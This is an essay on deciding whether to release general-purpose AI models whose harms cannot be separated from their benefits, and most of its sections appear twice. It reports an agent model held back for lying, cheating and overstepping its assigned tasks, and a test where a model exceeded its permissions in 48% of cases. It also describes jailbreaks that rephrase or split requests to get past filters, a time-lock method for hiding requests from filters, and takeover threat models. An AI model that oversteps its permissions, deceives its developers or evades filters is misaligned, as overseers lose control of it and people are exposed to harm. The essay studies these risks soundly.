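# Deciding whether a general-purpose AI model is fit for public release when its harms cannot be isolated

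## The argument for refusing a general release

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, rather than the single one it was built for. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The same model can draft a letter, write a computer program, explain a medical report and, with suitable software, operate a computer. Developers train such a model by feeding a very large amount of text, images and other data through a network of simple calculating units and adjusting the strengths of the connections between them until the outputs improve. Those strengths, called weights, hold everything the model has learned. Because developers don't write each ability into the model separately, they can't remove one by deleting a line of code.

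A general release makes a model available to anyone who signs up or pays, without vetting. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by early 2026. At that scale, even a rare harm affects many people.

Some harms are defects that the developer can fix, but others come from the same ability, manner or drive that makes the model useful. A harm is inseparable if the developer cannot remove it without also removing much of the model's benefit. According to one argument, a model with a serious inseparable harm should not get a general release.

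### Who decides, and what the options are

The developer usually decides whether a model is fit for release. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) found no standards body for this decision and noted that the expertise to foresee a system's effects on society is "rarely housed in one organization". Three years later, Bengio and colleagues still found no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

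Companies usually assess their own models before release. Staff and invited outsiders test the model, and the company compares the results with its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which its own rules require stronger safeguards. It then reports the tests, risks and safeguards in a document called a system card. Twelve companies published or updated such rules in 2025, mostly without any law requiring it. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, so in any release a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until the public has it.

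Governments have started trying to influence these decisions. In spring 2026 the White House reportedly asked Anthropic not to widen access to its model Claude Mythos. In Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, Shakeel Hashim agreed that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy capabilities that matter to national security. But he objected that the White House had no specific authority to block a release and no fixed thresholds for doing so.

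Between keeping a model in-house and publishing all of it there are several stopping points. Solaiman arranged them as a gradient of six levels, using systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022. One of the six, staged release, is really a way of moving along the scale. The other five are these:

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
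| Fully closed | Nothing directly; they may not know that the model exists | Google's Imagen in 2022 | Anything |
| Hosted access | Use the model through a particular app or website | Midjourney | Change it, block users, withdraw it |
| API access | Connect their own software to the model on the developer's servers | GPT-3 | The same, and track or limit each customer's use |
| Downloadable | Run, study and alter the model on their own machines | DeepSeek R1 | Nothing about copies that people already have |
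| Fully open | All of that, and retrace how the developer built it, from its data and code | GPT-J | Nothing about copies that people already have |

Releasing open weights, a model's numerical parameters published for download, is a big step because the developer cannot take them back. Bengio and colleagues point out that websites can delete the files, but a motivated person will find a copy elsewhere. Users can also retrain the model until its safeguards are gone. Open weights also let researchers examine the model, let people keep sensitive data on their own machines, and let groups with little money adapt it, for instance to a minority language. In a comment to the US government, OpenAI recalled that it had offered an early model only through an API because, with an open model, "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

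Unless a model is fully open, its developer can also restrict who has access to it. Restrictions work much better on hosted models than on downloadable ones. Solaiman cites the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its developer, Stability AI, planned to offer hosted access first and release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

You can't tell from any of these levels how many people will use a model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which is whether a component is available, from access, which is whether people have the money, equipment and skill to use it. To run Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, a user needed at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. To use GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI kept private, a user needed only a web browser. A closed model with a pleasant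 interface can therefore reach far more people, including malicious people with few computer skills, than an open model that hardly anybody can run. The cost barrier falls over time, and small versions of DeepSeek's R1 already ran on a personal computer in 2025.

Bengio and colleagues treat the choice among these options as itself a safety measure. The options they list include staged release to limited groups, access through controlled online services, and licences or use policies that forbid certain applications. They present this choice as one layer of protection among several since, in their view, every safeguard has gaps and another may catch what gets through. They make no policy recommendations, so they do not say when a model should not be released at all.

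### The argument in three premises

The argument for refusal runs as follows.

1. A general release of the model would cause serious harm.
2. The developer cannot remove that harm without losing much of the model's benefit.
3. Nobody should sell a product with such a harm to everyone.

Therefore the developer should not give the model a general release.

This form of the argument is a reconstruction, because people who write about AI releases tend to defend only one of its steps, or a conclusion close to this one, and leave the rest unsaid. Johns Hopkins University came close to the full argument in a comment quoted in *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. The university thought the risks of open models with dangerous biological abilities were grave enough that the government should prepare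 export controls, but not yet impose them. Bengio and colleagues hold a weaker, procedural version, that developers should evaluate the risks before publishing a model's weights, to avoid catastrophic harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any dispute must be about whether the premises are true. Premise 1 is a forecast, and developers often have to make it with little evidence. In 2025 several of them could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. They released the models anyway, with extra safeguards. Whether that was right depends partly on how certain one must be of a harm before acting on it. The precautionary principle, which says that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against a serious threat, would require little certainty.

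Premise 3 is too strong. A kitchen knife cuts fingers because it is sharp, and nobody can make a safe one that still cuts meat, yet shops sell knives to nearly every adult who wants one. The premise needs the added condition that the harm outweighs the benefit. Courts apply a similar condition to defective goods in the risk-utility test, weighing a product's dangers against its usefulness, given how else the maker could have designed it.

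Once the premise includes that comparison, the result depends heavily on who is in the group. Suppose a million people would use a model and gain $100 each, but one of them would also use it to do $200 million of damage. A general release would then cause a net loss of $100 million. If vetting excluded that person and, by mistake, half of the others, this narrower release would prevent the damage and still bring the remaining users about $50 million. So even if the argument against a general release is sound, it does not show that the developer should keep the model from everybody.

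### Where inseparable harm comes from

The first half of premise 2, that the developer cannot remove the harm, is easiest to believe for abilities. An ability is dual-use if people can turn it to both protective and harmful ends, as when finding a software flaw helps one person to fix it and another to exploit it. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening something malicious. The email's text can be ordinary because the malicious part is in the link or attachment, which the model is never shown. They argue that to make a model refuse phishing emails, a developer would have to make it refuse emails in general, including those that marketing departments need.

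Some dual-use abilities have harmful uses that are easier to separate from the legitimate ones, and this can vary even within the same model. Few people outside specialist laboratories need detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, so refusing that help hinders fewer legitimate users.

A model's manner can also do harm. A chatbot might be warm, agree readily and be available at any hour. One user enjoys its company at the end of the day, while another, who was lonelier to begin with, talks to it instead of ringing a friend. The developer cannot reduce the warmth for only the second user unless it can tell the two apart. Bengio and colleagues report that companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show increased loneliness and less social contact. These findings do not establish whether the apps make people lonely or attract people who already are. OpenAI's GPT-4o is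 the best-known case of a model whose manner divided its users in this way.

Here the person at risk is usually the user, whereas the victim of a phishing email is a third party who never chose to use the model. The remedy therefore has to differ, because checking users for criminal intent does not protect a lonely user.

The remaining source of inseparable harm is a trained tendency to keep working at a task until it is done, which may be called a drive without implying feelings. It matters most in agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent needs some persistence to be useful, but one that never gives up may go around an obstacle that somebody put there on purpose. OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back in September 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent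 in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behaviour, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help, and that in internal tests it took actions beyond its assigned tasks. The fact that the two traits appeared together doesn't prove that they can't be separated.

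### Replies, and the premise each one attacks

A developer who wants to release can deny premise 2 and argue that the harm can be removed. This is sometimes right, and one test result supports it for drives. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond what it has permission to do. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards of the public product, did so in 48% of cases. GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, did so in 0%, so more capable models don't necessarily overstep more. But OpenAI held back the 6.1 version of the same model within the month over this kind of behaviour, which suggests that a developer may have to solve the problem again for each new model.

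Removal can mean altering the model's training, or leaving the ability in place and putting a filter in front of it. The filter is often a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Users can sometimes get past a filter with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that evades its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues found that users could still sometimes obtain harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. Filters can also produce false positives, which are harmless requests or people that a filter or check wrongly treats as dangerous or ineligible. If a classifier produces many of them, it blocks benefits along with harms, and premise 2 is true of the filter as well.

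Premise 1, that the release would *cause* harm, faces a different objection. A release causes little harm if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. What matters is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Narayanan and Kapoor applied this reasoning to biological weapons, arguing that the information was already on the internet and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. That was a fair point about the models of the time, but it is weaker now that developers have been unable to rule out that their models give novices real help.

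It also gets easier each year for a developer to claim that others already supply an ability, because open-weight models closely follow the leading closed ones. Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year at the end of 2025. They also object to relying on this claim, because each release may add only a little to the risk from existing models, and the next developer then measures from the new, higher level. After enough releases that each seem acceptable, the total risk can reach a level that nobody would have accepted at the start.

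Another reply, that the benefits are larger, disputes premise 3. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, makes this case most bluntly. It recommends that companies not delay a public release unless they also slow down development and their own internal use of the model. The post focuses mainly on the danger of a takeover, in which an AI system seizes control for its own ends or for a handful of people. A system capable of that would get its goals from an earlier model that did the company's research, so the decisive moment comes inside the company, before anyone debates a release. Meanwhile, a delay widens the gap between what the company has and what the public has seen, so fewer outsiders can study the model, defend themselves with it or notice how far the technology has come.

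The author acknowledges weaknesses in the case for release. Delay probably does reduce misuse by criminals and terrorists in the short term, though its effect over one to five years is unclear. Releasing a model also helps competitors speed up their own AI research, which the author considers plausibly the biggest drawback. I would add that the post's case depends on a danger that grows inside the company while the model is withheld from the public. A chatbot that makes lonely people lonelier poses no such danger in-house, so the post gives little reason to release a model with harms of that kind.

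## The argument for refusing a general release

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The same model can draft a letter, write a computer program, explain a medical report and, with suitable software, operate a computer. Developers train such a model by feeding a very large amount of text, images and other data through a network of simple calculating units and adjusting the strengths of the connections until the outputs improve. Those strengths, called weights, hold everything the model has learned. Developers don't write each ability in separately, so they can't remove one by deleting a line of code.

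A general release makes a model available to anyone who signs up or pays, without vetting. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research that more than 100 experts helped produce. At that scale, even a rare harm affects many people.

Some harms are defects that the developer can fix. Others come from the same ability, manner or drive that makes the model useful. A harm is inseparable if the developer cannot remove it without also removing much of the benefit. On one view, a developer should not give a general release to a model with a serious inseparable harm.

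### Who decides, and what the options are

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) found no standards body for these decisions and noted that the expertise to foresee a system's effects on society is "rarely housed in one organization". Three years later, Bengio and colleagues still found no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

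Companies usually assess their own models before release. Staff and invited outsiders test the model, and the company compares the results with its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which its own rules require stronger safeguards. It then reports the tests, risks and safeguards in a document called a system card. Twelve companies published or updated rules of this sort in 2025, mostly without any law requiring it. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability in any model can go unnoticed until after its release.

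Governments have started to pressure developers over release decisions. In spring 2026, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic not to widen access to its model Claude Mythos. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, agreed that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy capabilities that matter to national security, but objected that the White House had no specific authority to block a release and no fixed thresholds for doing so.

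Between keeping a model in-house and publishing all of it there are several stopping points. Solaiman arranged them as a gradient of six levels, using systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022. One of the six, staged release, is really a way of moving along the scale. The other five are these:

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
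| Fully closed | Nothing directly; they may not know that the model exists | Google's Imagen in 2022 | Anything |
| Hosted access | Use the model through a particular app or website | Midjourney | Change it, block users, withdraw it |
| API access | Connect their own software to the model on the developer's servers | GPT-3 | The same, and track or limit each customer's use |
| Downloadable | Run, study and alter the model on their own machines | DeepSeek R1 | Nothing about copies that people already have |
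| Fully open | All of that, and retrace how the developer built it, from its data and code | GPT-J | Nothing about copies that people already have |

The big step in releasing a model is publishing its weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can then download, because the developer cannot take them back. Websites can delete the files, as Bengio and colleagues point out, but a motivated person will find a copy elsewhere, and users can retrain the model until its safeguards are gone. Open weights also let researchers examine the model, let people keep sensitive data on their own machines, and let groups with little money adapt it, for instance to a minority language. In a comment to the US government, OpenAI recalled that it had offered an early model only through an API because, with an open model, "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

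At any level short of fully open, the developer can also choose who gets access to the model. This gating works much better on hosted models than on downloads. Solaiman gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its developer, Stability AI, began with hosted access and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

How openly a model is released does not determine how many people will use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, whether a component is available, from access, whether people have the money, equipment and skill to use it. Running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B required at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers, whereas using GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI kept private, required a web browser. A closed model with a pleasant interface can therefore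 reach far more people, including malicious people with few computer skills, than an open one that hardly anybody can run. The cost barrier falls over time, however. Small versions of DeepSeek's R1 already ran on a personal computer in 2025.

Bengio and colleagues treat the choice among these options as a safety measure. Their list includes staged release to limited groups, access through controlled online services, and licences or use policies that forbid certain applications. They present it as one layer among several, reasoning that every safeguard has flaws and another layer may catch what one misses. They make no specific policy recommendations, so they do not say when a model should not be released at all.

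### The argument in three premises

The argument for refusal runs as follows.

1. A general release of the model would cause serious harm.
2. The developer cannot remove that harm without losing much of the model's benefit.
3. Nobody should sell a product with such a harm to everyone.

Therefore the developer should not give the model a general release.

This argument is a reconstruction, because people who write about AI releases tend to defend one of its steps, or a similar conclusion, and leave the rest unstated. Johns Hopkins University came close to it in a comment quoted in NTIA's *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* (NTIA is the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy). The university thought open models with dangerous biological abilities were risky enough that the government should prepare export controls, but not yet impose them. Bengio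 and colleagues hold a weaker, procedural version, which is that developers should evaluate a model's risks before publishing its weights, to avoid catastrophic harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any dispute must be about whether the premises are true. Premise 1 is a forecast that developers often have to make with little evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. They released the models anyway, with extra safeguards. Whether that was right depends partly on how sure one must be of a harm before acting on it. Under the precautionary principle, lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against a serious threat, so the required level of confidence would be low.

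Premise 3 is too strong. A kitchen knife cuts fingers because it is sharp, and nobody can make a safe one that still cuts meat, yet shops sell knives to nearly every adult who wants one. The premise should also require that the harm outweigh the benefit. Courts apply a similar standard, the risk-utility test, in product defect cases. They weigh a product's dangers against its usefulness, given how else the maker could have designed it.

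The result of that comparison depends heavily on who is in the group. Suppose that a million people would each gain $100 from using a model, but one of them would also use it to do $200 million of damage. A general release would then cause a net loss of $100 million. If the developer instead released the model only to vetted users, and the vetting excluded that person along with half of the others, the remaining users would gain $50 million and the damage would not happen. So the argument, even if it is sound, does not show that the developer should keep the model from everybody.

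### Where inseparable harm comes from

Premise 2 is easiest to believe for abilities. An ability is dual-use if people can use it both to protect and to harm. Finding a software flaw, for example, helps one person to fix it and another to exploit it. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening something malicious. The text of the email can be ordinary, because the malicious part is in the link or attachment, which the model has no access to. They argue that to make a model refuse to write phishing emails, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails at all, so marketing departments could no longer use it to write theirs.

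Harmful uses can be easier to separate from legitimate ones for some abilities than for others, even within the same model. Few people outside specialist laboratories need detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, so refusing that help affects fewer legitimate users.

A chatbot's manner can also do harm. Suppose a chatbot is warm, agreeable and available at any hour. One user finds it pleasant company, while another, lonelier to begin with, talks to it instead of ringing a friend. Both get the same warmth, and the developer cannot reduce it for only the lonelier user unless it can tell the two apart. Bengio and colleagues report that companion apps, which sell this sort of company, have tens of millions of users, and that a small share of them show increased loneliness and less social contact. These patterns do not establish whether the apps make people lonely or attract people who already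 are. OpenAI's GPT-4o is the best-known case of a model whose manner divided its users in this way.

Here the person at risk is usually the user, whereas the victim of a phishing email is a third party who never signed up for anything. The remedy must therefore differ, because a check for criminal intent would not protect a lonely user.

The remaining source of inseparable harm is a trained tendency to keep working at a task despite obstacles. It matters most in agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent needs some persistence to be useful, but one that never stops may go around an obstacle that somebody put there on purpose. OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, which it held back in September 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that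 OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behaviour, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be much better at handling tasks without human help, but that it took actions beyond the scope of its tasks in internal tests. The two traits appeared together, but this doesn't prove that they can't be separated.

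### Replies, and the premise each one attacks

A developer who wants to release can deny premise 2 by arguing that the harm can be removed. Sometimes this is right, and for drives one test result supports it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it exceeds its permissions. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the public product's safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. More capable models therefore don't necessarily overstep more. But OpenAI held back version 6.1 within the month because of unauthorized behaviour, which suggests that a developer may have to solve the problem again for each new model.

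A developer can remove a harmful ability by altering the model's training, or leave the ability in place and put a filter in front of it. The filter is often a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. Filters can miss jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues found that users could still sometimes obtain harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. A filter or other check can also produce false positives, which are harmless requests or people that it wrongly treats as dangerous or ineligible. If a classifier produces many of them, it blocks the benefit along with the harm, and premise 2 holds for the filter as well.

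A different objection targets Premise 1, that the release would *cause* harm. A release causes little harm if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, so what matters is its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Narayanan and Kapoor reasoned this way about biological weapons, writing that the information was already on the internet and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. That was a fair point about the models of the time, but it is weaker now that developers have been unable to rule out that their models could give novices real help.

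It is also easy to claim that others already supply an ability, because open-weight models closely follow the leading closed ones. Bengio and colleagues estimated the gap at less than a year at the end of 2025. They also note that relying on this claim can let risk accumulate. Each release may add only a little to the risk from existing models, but the next developer then measures from the new, higher level, so a series of acceptable releases can add up to a risk that nobody would have accepted at the start.

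Another reply disputes premise 3, holding that the benefits of release are larger. The bluntest version is *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, which recommends that companies not delay a public release unless they also slow down development and their own internal use of the model. Its main concern is a takeover, in which an AI system seizes control for its own ends or for a handful of people. The post argues that a system capable of this would get its goals from an earlier model that did the company's research, so the decisive moment would come inside the company, before anyone debates a release. Meanwhile, a delay would widen the gap between what the company has and what the public has seen, and fewer outsiders could study the model, defend themselves with it or notice how far the technology has come.

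The author concedes that delay probably reduces misuse by criminals and terrorists in the short term, though the effect over one to five years is less clear. Releasing a model also helps competitors speed up their own AI research, which the author considers plausibly the biggest downside. The argument for release doesn't apply to every harm, because it rests on a danger that grows inside the company while the public waits. A chatbot that makes lonely people lonelier poses no such danger inside the company, so the post gives little reason to release a model with harms of that kind.

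Others worry more about concentrated power than about takeover. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail or backfire, because they would put power in few hands. Howard was writing against proposed laws, when models were far weaker, but the worry applies just as well to a company that keeps its best model for itself and a few chosen clients. NTIA declined to judge whether open weights brought more added risk than added benefit, because it thought models were changing too fast for anyone to say.

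Finally, a developer can accept all three premises and the conclusion but still give some people access. The three main ways are age gating, tiered access and staged release. Age gating means refusing or changing a service for people the company judges to be under a set age. It helps with harms to young users but doesn't protect vulnerable adults. Tiered access means giving different groups access to different abilities of the same model, usually after vetting. It suits dual-use abilities, where a hospital's security team and an anonymous stranger pose very different risks. Staged release means widening access step by step, with checks between steps. The forum post *Staged release* explains that in 2019 the term meant publishing the weights of weaker versions of a model before the full one, and that it now mostly means offering an online model to a small group first.

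Developers combine staged release with restricted access. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model to selected organisations first and planned to open it to paying customers within days, while keeping its strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. CFG's *Beyond the binary* proposes tiers for open weights too, with the degree of openness depending on demonstrated safety and the risks of the setting. Moving to a more open tier can't be undone, since a developer can close an online service but can't recall downloaded weights.

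Any such limit depends on how well the developer knows who is using the model. Solaiman pointed out that a company cannot fully monitor whether approved users share their screens or passwords, but still thought restricting access was worthwhile because it makes sharing harder. The blog post against delay objects instead that a release to a few partners misses most of the benefits of a public one, however well it keeps other people out.

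## Removing a dangerous ability from a model

If a developer could remove the dangerous ability from a model and leave the rest intact, nobody would have to vet users or stagger the release. According to Premise 2 of the argument for refusal, a developer cannot do this without losing much of the benefit. The early debate about this premise relied mostly on examples. Since 2025, researchers have also built models that lack knowledge of a chosen subject and measured what else the models lost.

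### Harm that depends on context

The 2024 AI Snake Oil essay that supplied the phishing example is an early argument for premise 2. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that safety is not a property of a model, because whether an answer does harm usually depends on facts the model doesn't have. A model that gets a question about a poem cannot tell whether the answer will end up in a pupil's graded essay. Even if a developer managed to train a model never to state a falsehood, a propagandist could still ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards. On social media, this may even work better than lying. The essay cites research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

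Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They first included sexual images of adults made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model has no way to determine who consented. It can refuse those images only by refusing all nudes. Many developers accept this restriction because refusing nudes makes a model much less limited than refusing to write emails would. So a developer who can't isolate a harm may still be able to remove it without making the model much less useful.

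A reply from May 2024, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objected that the claim was too broad. It argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product around it, and that deciding which takes skill. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) made a similar distinction in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Safety engineers traditionally assess a system in the setting where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads at particular speeds. Assessments of the most advanced AI models instead tend to cover what a model could do in any setting, such as explain how to make a bomb. The traditional assessment is very hard for a general release because the developer can't list the settings where people will use the model.

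Biology is probably the weakest example in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They argue that most of a bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary bioengineering, so a model that was certain not to help would have to refuse all questions about the field. This argument depends on how closely dangerous and useful knowledge overlap, which an experiment can test.

### A limit on filters outside the model

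*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no outside filter can reliably block harmful requests.

One setup pairs a powerful model that nobody trusts with a separate filter that examines each prompt before the model gets it. The filter's makers may send the model as many prompts as they like while building the filter, but they can't use the model's weights. The filter must let ordinary prompts through, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything. It must also run much faster than the model, which is realistic because anyone with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead.

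The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. In a time-lock puzzle, the sender can seal a message quickly, but anyone else needs a long calculation to open it. The calculation takes *t* steps, and each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't speed it up. Cryptographers have had a candidate for such a puzzle since 1996, though its security rests on an assumption.

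Under these conditions, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no fast filter can distinguish from the innocent ones. Each harmful request is hidden in a puzzle that looks like ordinary text and takes *t* steps to solve. The model can run for that many steps, so it solves the puzzle and carries out the request, but the filter has to finish sooner and can't detect the request.

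Ball and colleagues prove a related result for filters that check answers. It holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model, but only if the harm is hard to recognise. They give the example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client.

The theorem establishes that such a model exists but doesn't show that Claude or GPT is one. Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, since they designed it to open the puzzles. They answer that contrived weaknesses in cryptography tend to become real, and point to a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network, through a flaw that people had considered theoretical. The result also doesn't establish what share of ordinary criminals a filter stops, or rule out filters that can examine the model's internal workings. If anything, it is a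 reason to change the model itself instead of relying on a filter outside it.

### Leaving texts out of the training data

A model can't reveal information it never learned, so one approach is to leave dangerous texts out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models had the same design and amount of training, but some were trained without texts related to biological weapons.

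The filter first searched each document for terms such as "pathogen" and passed those that contained fewer than two of them. The stronger version removed all the others, about 8% of the documents in the main part of training. In the weaker version, a classifier rechecked the flagged documents for the last part of training, and the researchers restored those it classified as harmless. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

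To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no noticeable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. After 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, the filtered models still lacked most of the knowledge that had been filtered out.

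This is good evidence that a model can lose the dangerous part of bioengineering without losing all of bioengineering. However, the unfiltered model got only about half of the original questions right, so there was less to remove than in a leading model. The filtered models could also answer questions well when the researchers supplied a paper's abstract containing the answer. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them, so a search tool could undo some of the protection. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the paper that way could also read it without the model.

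The filter was also imprecise. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. The rest was harmless text that the model lost with no safety benefit, and standard tests may not show how much this hurt its performance.

One remedy is to remove passages from the training data instead of whole documents, because a model can learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 picked up some French from short quotations in its English training documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to test for truly dangerous abilities, so they filtered out medical content as a stand-in and tried to keep biology.

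In their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, this set medical learning back so far that an unfiltered model could match it with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered instead, an unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or subjects outside science.

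The choice of medicine also shows that filtering can't separate good uses of a subject from bad ones. A developer can use filtering to remove one subject and leave others, but removing medicine takes it away from doctors as well as poisoners. Filtering therefore does little harm to legitimate users only when few of them need the subject.

### Keeping the ability in a removable part

If some people need the subject, the developer can try to store it in one part of the model and remove that part from the public version. Shilov and colleagues reserved a small share of the weights in each layer of a model for biology. Training on texts labelled as biology adjusted only the reserved weights. For some of the other texts, the researchers switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

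This method tolerates mislabelled texts better than filtering does. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled biology texts mostly change the weights there anyway. The model needed only about 5 or 6% more computing power to reach the same level in general subjects. But the model had only 254 million weights and learned from Wikipedia, so Shilov and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept.

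In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. They gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which the developer can switch on or off for each user, so one training run replaces five. In tests on models of up to 5 billion weights, switching off a module reduced performance on its subject more as the models got larger, while performance on other subjects fell only slightly. This would suit tiered access, with virology switched on for a vaccine laboratory and off for everyone else.

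The cybersecurity module that Roland and colleagues built is less reassuring than it sounds. They trained it on security research papers and kept mainstream programming languages in the common part of the model. They also separated Lisp, as a stand-in for a rare or private body of code. Separating security literature and one unusual language is much easier than separating the skill of finding flaws in ordinary software.

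Both of these methods require training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead worked on finished models in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, including a version of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion weights. All three of their models contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Jin and colleagues added eight experts to each layer, trained the model to send the dangerous subject to them, cut those experts out and then cleaned up some of what remained. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the original model and after the removal. Guessing would score 25% on the dangerous subjects.

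| Model | Subject removed | Dangerous subject | General knowledge | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Biology | 83.2 → 32.4 | 82.4 → 77.2 | 85.8 → 83.3 |
| Intern-S2 | Biology | 83.4 → 29.6 | 85.0 → 81.0 | 87.1 → 83.8 |
| Gemma 4 | Biology | 78.9 → 33.6 | 74.3 → 68.7 | 71.4 → 66.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | Cybersecurity | 57.6 → 28.2 | 82.4 → 80.7 | 85.8 → 83.2 |
| Intern-S2 | Cybersecurity | 58.9 → 26.3 | 85.0 → 84.1 | 87.1 → 83.9 |
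| Gemma 4 | Cybersecurity | 50.8 → 29.4 | 74.3 → 71.9 | 71.4 → 53.6 |

These figures are some of the most useful on premise 2 in 2026 because the models are fairly large and recent. The headline loss of general knowledge for Qwen3.5 is under 3 points, but that compares the model with and without the extra experts. Compared with the original model, the loss is 5.2 points. Most of the loss is in subjects related to the one removed. After the removal of biology, ten biology and health subjects account for 57 to 75% of the decline, although they make up only 15% of the general-knowledge questions. A nurse might therefore notice a loss that someone using the model for contract law would hardly notice.

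Gemma's drop of almost 18 points in maths shows that removing a dangerous ability can also weaken abilities far from the one targeted. Further ordinary training brought the score back to 69.9, close to the 72.2 that the original model reached with the same training. This training also brought back some of the dangerous biology, to between 41 and 55% across the three models, though much less than with older methods. Jin and colleagues put the extra experts back for the training and removed them again afterwards, so the comparison doesn't show what someone could restore in a downloaded copy.

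### Why coding skill is harder to remove

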